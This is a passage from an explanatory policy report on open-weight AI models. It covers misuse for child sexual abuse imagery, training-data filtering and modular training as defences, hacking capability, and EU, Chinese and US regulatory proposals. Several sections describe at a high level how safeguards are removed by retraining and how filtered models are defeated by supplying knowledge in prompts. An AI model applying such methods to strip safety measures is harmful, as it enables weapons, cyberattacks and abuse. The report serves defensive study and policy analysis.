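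The evidence of misuse is much clearer for images. Casper and colleagues describe modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal.

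Kapoor and colleagues' method helps to show why open weights add so much to the risk of child sexual abuse images. Making fake images used to take skill and time. Someone with a downloaded model can now produce as many as they like, with no service to block the requests or report the user. The usual defence compares images with a database of known ones, so it does not recognise new ones. Charities and the police have more material to examine, and may spend time searching for a child who does not exist while a real one needs help. Many of the images do show real children, because offenders can use photographs to make a model imitate a particular child.

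Nobody has good figures for how many of these offenders would have used something else if developers had not published the models, but the harm is already happening on a large scale.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that people who have a model's weights can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards trained into it. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the information needed to answer them. Some researchers have therefore tried to prevent models from learning dangerous information at all, so that an attacker would have to train them on it.

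The main experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from AISI, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights:

1. They searched the training data for terms connected with biological weapons. This was cheap enough to do for every document.
2. A small AI classifier read the suspicious documents and decided which to remove.
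3. They trained some models on the filtered data and others on the full data.
4. They then acted as attackers and tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed.

The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about those threats. By the researchers' measure, filtering was more than ten times as effective against this retraining as defences added after training.

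Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Losing them might hurt a model for biologists even if it did not hurt a general assistant. A developer may also discover that the filter failed only after a long training run, and then have to start again.

*Deep Ignorance* also found a serious weakness. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt or let them find it with a search tool, because they had learned to read and reason as usual. An attacker who already has the right documents can therefore get help understanding them. Filtering still makes the attacker find those documents, which may stop a beginner who doesn't know what to look for. It gives less protection when the model can search the web itself.

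Nobody knows how well the method works on larger models. GLM-5.3 has about 110 times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and larger models may need less text to learn something. If 0.01% of a collection as large as Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens were dangerous and a filter caught 99% of that, 5.5 million tokens would remain, the equivalent of 55 books of 100,000 tokens each. A very capable model might learn a lot from them even if a small one learned little.

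OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective when they studied gpt-oss, which suggests that success depends on how the filtering is done. Developers seldom say how much they filtered or what it cost, so outsiders cannot easily tell why one attempt succeeded and another failed. Based on the published results, Casper and colleagues think that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It is less effective at changing general behaviour, such as a willingness to write abuse, or at removing a narrow scientific topic, which a model can probably reconstruct from related subjects.

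AISI nevertheless counts filtering as one of the two most important measures for open weights. The other is a pre-release audit in which testers with full access to the model try to retrain it for harmful use. AISI helped to run *Deep Ignorance*, so its view of filtering is not independent, though it notes that Anthropic reached a similar result.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

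If a developer filters dangerous text out of its training data, the model also can't help legitimate biologists with the missing subjects. Modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have been studying, is meant to avoid this. The developer keeps the dangerous text but confines what the model learns from it to one part of the network.

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. In modular training, the developer reserves some weights for dangerous knowledge and uses the rest for everything else. Texts labelled dangerous change only the reserved weights, which the developer can delete after training before publishing the rest. The developer can also keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users, such as a vaccine laboratory. With filtering, it would have to train two models to offer both versions.

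The method may also tolerate labelling mistakes. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it like any other. In modular training, M already contains related knowledge, so the model tends to use and strengthen M when it trains on a similar unlabelled document. Deleting M then removes some of what the model learned from that document.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested a version of this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. When some of the labels were wrong, the method kept more of the useful knowledge than filtering did for the same amount of removal. Restoring the biology by retraining took seven times as many steps as it did after a common method of making a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

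These results are encouraging, but the model had only 254 million weights, about 3,000 times fewer than GLM-5.3, and encyclopedia articles are much easier to sort by subject than the whole web. A model with part of its network removed can still use information in its prompt, so supplying the missing knowledge there would probably defeat this method too. The complete model also remains on the developer's servers, where someone could steal it.

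### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

Both methods look most promising for biological weapons, where a developer can identify specialised knowledge that most users don't need. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, because the harmful skill is closely tied to useful ones. A programmer who understands how a flaw lets someone take over a machine is better at avoiding such flaws. After its break-in, Hugging Face used a model to explain what the intruder had done, which required the model to interpret attack commands.

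Hacking also depends less on rare facts. In ExploitBench, the tester gives the model the flawed version of a program and the official fix, and the model has to work out an attack. The test therefore supplies everything the model needs to know about the flaw, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was supplied to them. A developer could remove every article about hacking from the training data and still publish a model that reads code well enough to see what the fix corrects.

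Filtering the training data might have some effect on the results that depend on memory. If GLM-5.3 had not been trained on the open-source programs that Irregular used, it could not have compared the altered code with the original. But training on open-source programs also helps a model learn to write software, and few people would want a coding model trained without any.

A more practical approach would be to leave skills that the developer adds late in training out of the public release. GLM-5.3's extra hacking skill came from practice in controlled environments, according to Axios, so Z.ai could have published a version without that practice and kept the stronger one for vetted defenders. Finding flaws and attacking through them also seem to be partly separate abilities. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.2 was only a few points behind Mythos 5 at finding flaws but scored less than a third as much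 at developing attacks. Defenders constantly need to find flaws but develop attacks less often, mainly to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix at once.

This would have left many small companies without the stronger tool. It would only have delayed teams able to give GLM-5.2 similar training, though that takes far more skill and computing power than removing a refusal. Casper and colleagues accept that no safeguard will survive enough retraining on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make misuse too much trouble. That may be enough to deter a gang of thieves, but it would hardly hinder a government with its own AI researchers.

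AISI points out that a developer that discovers a problem after release can still slow the model's spread by ending downloads and publishing a safer replacement. But criminals can keep using the old model.

If developers can't remove hacking skill without making a model less useful to programmers, much of the protection has to come from fixing software before open models catch up with closed ones. Suppose a closed model finds a serious flaw on the day of its release. The program's maintainers take a month to write a fix, and a hospital takes another four months to install it. If an equally capable open model appears after seven months, the hospital has two months to spare. If it appears after four, criminals have a month to attack. Installing the fix within a month of its release would protect the hospital in both cases.

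## What the law asks of open releases, and what it might ask

A government could give that hospital more time by making developers test dangerous models before release, or by slowing the training of new ones. So far the EU, China and the United States have mostly left developers free to publish weights, though the EU attaches the most conditions.

### What open models escape in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. PPC Land reports that the European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for such a model at 10²³ arithmetic operations during training. Open models are exempt from some of the duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

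| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity | No | Yes |

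A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that follow its copyright chapter must respect websites' instructions to crawlers, avoid sites flagged for piracy and give copyright holders a way to complain. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that this chapter also covers open models.

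The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For the larger Olmo 3 model, 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion is about 1.1 × 10²⁴. That makes it a general-purpose model, but at about a tenth of the higher threshold it keeps the exemption. A model of the same size would need about 52 trillion tokens to lose it.

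For a model to be exempt, its licence must also let people use, change and share it, and the Commission's guidelines rule out licences with special conditions for the largest users. GLM-5.3 might lose the exemption because of its security review for big hosting companies, even if it posed no systemic risk.

Some duties are hard to apply to published weights. A developer can test the model before release, but afterwards it can report only the incidents it hears about. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who modifies a model also takes on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest a simpler test based on whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning like Ai2's, at under 10%, would fall below that. Small companies that fine-tune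 a model would therefore avoid a developer's duties, even if they made it much better at hacking.

### Chinese guidance

In China, advice on open models comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee published version 3.0 of its AI safety framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and state prohibited uses.

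The framework is not binding law. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. A company that ignores it may therefore have trouble later, but a criminal who has downloaded a model does not face that risk.

TC260 has grown more concerned about AI misuse. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is making cyberattacks larger and more automated, though the framework still makes innovation its first priority. The previous version had already given more attention to the abuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Beijing may eventually go further. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) mentions reports that the government was considering export restrictions on new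 open-weight models. Such restrictions could end open releases altogether, because anyone abroad can download a public file.

### From monitoring to the dispute of July 2026

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, recommended monitoring open weights instead of restricting them. It found too little evidence to justify limits on the models then available, but did not rule out limits on later ones. It said the government should collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act.

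The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 also did not restrict open weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes the odd result that a developer could avoid the control by giving the model to everyone, because "published" weights were exempt. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. That August, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that he opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

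Kimi K3 tested that position. Moonshot announced the model in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Uren notes that one independent index ranked it third among all models and another ranked it second. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials again wanted to limit Chinese open models. They had considered four measures the year before:

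- adding Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence;
- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using Chinese models;
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against the models.

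Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four, but some of them had since left. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had also held off on the listings to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved them.

Within days, officials turned from open weights to distillation. Kratsios defended open models and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Uren quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

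The industry letter followed on 24 July and Anthropic's reply on 27 July. The two disagreed about the dangers of open weights, but neither supported a ban. In early August the White House settled its voluntary framework for reviewing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

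Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile strengthened its defences, which it says cut by 90–99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that others could extract. Congress was considering two narrower measures, but neither had become law. A House bill would stop federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern", and a provision in the Senate's defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models linked to ten Chinese companies.

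The administration's next major step was a Commerce Department rule, issued on 16 November, to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). It also restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule does not stop Chinese companies from publishing their weights or American companies from downloading them.

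### Four proposals

| Proposal | What it would stop | Main cost | Does it reach foreign developers? | Does it reach downloaded copies? | Does it spare small developers and safety tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Lawful companies using Chinese models | Higher bills and fewer tools for defenders | It takes away customers, but they can still publish | Only where companies obey | No, unless it has exemptions |
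| Export controls on chips | Some training of powerful models abroad | Lost sales, and delays to harmless models too | Yes | No | Mostly, within the United States |
| Mandatory testing | Releases that fail the test | Testing and delay | Only with help from other governments or hosting sites | No | Yes, if it covers only very capable models |
| Liability safe harbour | Nothing directly, but it rewards careful releases | Some victims may lose compensation | Hardly | No | Only if small developers can afford the required practices |

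None of the four can recall a copy from a criminal's computer. The closest alternative is making hosting sites remove a model, which slows its spread but leaves gaps. Tse and colleagues warn that modified versions often lose the original's restrictions when people upload them again.

### A ban on business use

A broad ban would affect many companies. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. At the average prices Nagle and Yue found, a company that moved to closed models would pay about eight times as much per token. It could pay less by switching instead to an American open-weight model, such as Beam, which the startup Reflection AI released in October.

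Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloads could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Large companies and hosting services would probably obey anyway, because they face audits and have reputations to protect. The ban would therefore be most effective against the users Amodei worries about least. It would also have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, unless the law made an exception for defenders.

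Limits on government purchases are less burdensome, but it can be unclear which models they apply to. The Senate provision also covers models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones, including through fine-tuning or distillation. Cursor's coding agent might count, because Cursor used Kimi to help build it. Olmo 3 probably would not, because Ai2 used Alibaba's Qwen to write only one of its many datasets, but somebody would have to decide what counts as substantial. Alibaba's free filter, Qwen3Guard, could fall under the ban too, even though it is meant to block harmful content. The House bill has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

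### Export controls

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". Chips are a better chokepoint than weights because a company has to obtain chips physically or rent them.

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how hard it is to restrict access to a model. They required a licence for any foreign user, and Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare calls these the first export controls the United States had applied to an AI model rather than to chips. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, advertising access without borders.

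A developer that publishes weights is even less able to check who downloads them. Requiring a licence to export open weights would therefore come close to banning their publication, and would do nothing about misuse by Americans. Just Security predicts that weights would get past such controls and that the controls would reduce American influence. It recommends deciding how to release each model according to its risk.

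Chip controls can at least slow foreign developers. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If developers discovered how to add a dangerous skill at a random time between two releases, the average wait for the next release would rise from three months to six. That would give the hospital that needed one more month enough time to install its fix. But the controls would delay useful models just as much, and NVIDIA and other American companies would lose sales. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that fail in their aims and looking more to the companies that provide access to models.

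### Mandatory testing before release

Testing is the only one of the four proposals that involves checking the particular model for danger. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban but says there is no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), its reviews could be voluntary at first and binding later.

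An American law could forbid American sites and cloud companies from hosting untested models, but people could still download them from a foreign site, and the law could not make Moonshot, which is in Beijing, submit a model for testing. The EU can regulate foreign companies that want to sell there, but a company with no European business has less reason to comply. This is why Amodei wants China to take part, and why a test that only American developers have to pass could give Chinese models an advantage.

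The cost depends mainly on which models the law covers. A company that spends hundreds of millions on training can afford the $440,000 estimated earlier to retrain a model for testing, but it would be unreasonable to require the same for Shieldstral, a filter with 3 billion weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics fear safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. A high threshold for coverage, free testing tools and public testers would reduce that danger. The law would also have to specify which test results block a release, since Z.ai set a publication date for GLM-5.3 without specifying any.

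### Two kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. For open weights, it could protect a developer from lawsuits over other people's misuse if the developer had tested and documented the model and followed other set practices. The protection is valuable only if the developer might otherwise lose in court, and Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model to do harm.

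A developer facing a 1% chance of having to pay $100 million has an expected loss of $1 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on practices that remove the risk. If courts would never hold it responsible, the safe harbour would give it no reason to spend anything. The same is largely true of a Chinese company with no assets in the United States. If the safe harbour required a fixed list of practices, a developer could follow them all and still publish a dangerous model, leaving victims without compensation.

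The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law, the rules against firms combining to limit competition. Companies might want this because fear of antitrust action may deter them from testing models together, sharing information about dangers or pooling resources (Felstead, 2025). In return, the Manhattan Institute's proposal would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

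This would increase the number of open releases. Its main purpose is to give developers an American alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, with many hosts competing to offer it cheaply. It would put no duty on Chinese companies but might win over some of their users. Small developers could ignore it, and the large ones might produce better shared safety tests by working together.

The bargain has two weaknesses. Companies allowed to cooperate against distillation might also use that freedom to hinder cheaper competitors. And a company that risks losing its protection over a late release has a reason to want an easy test. The evaluators would need enough independence to fail a model, and the company should keep its protection when they do.

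### Money for shared tools and datasets

Governments could also pay for shared tools and datasets. According to PPC Land, the industry letter calls for public investment in datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. Even Anthropic and Mowshowitz, who worry about powerful open weights, support sharing safety tools. This funding would not require anyone to publish weights. It would help small developers most, and foreign ones could use the results too, but it would do nothing to stop a determined attacker.

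Some governments have committed money. The US National Science Foundation announced in August 2025 that it would put $75 million into an Ai2 project to build fully open models for science, with another $77 million from NVIDIA. The British government, through AISI, has paid for Inspect and most of the upkeep of Inspect Evals. Hedlin's proposal to spend tens of billions of dollars on American open-weight models has not gone beyond a proposal. It is more divisive because the money would pay for capable weights as well as tools.

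Maintaining tools costs far less than training models. Inspect Evals had to raise $50,000 from private donors, which is less than 0.1% of what the National Science Foundation contributed to Ai2. A government that wants quick results could start by paying to maintain tools that people already use.
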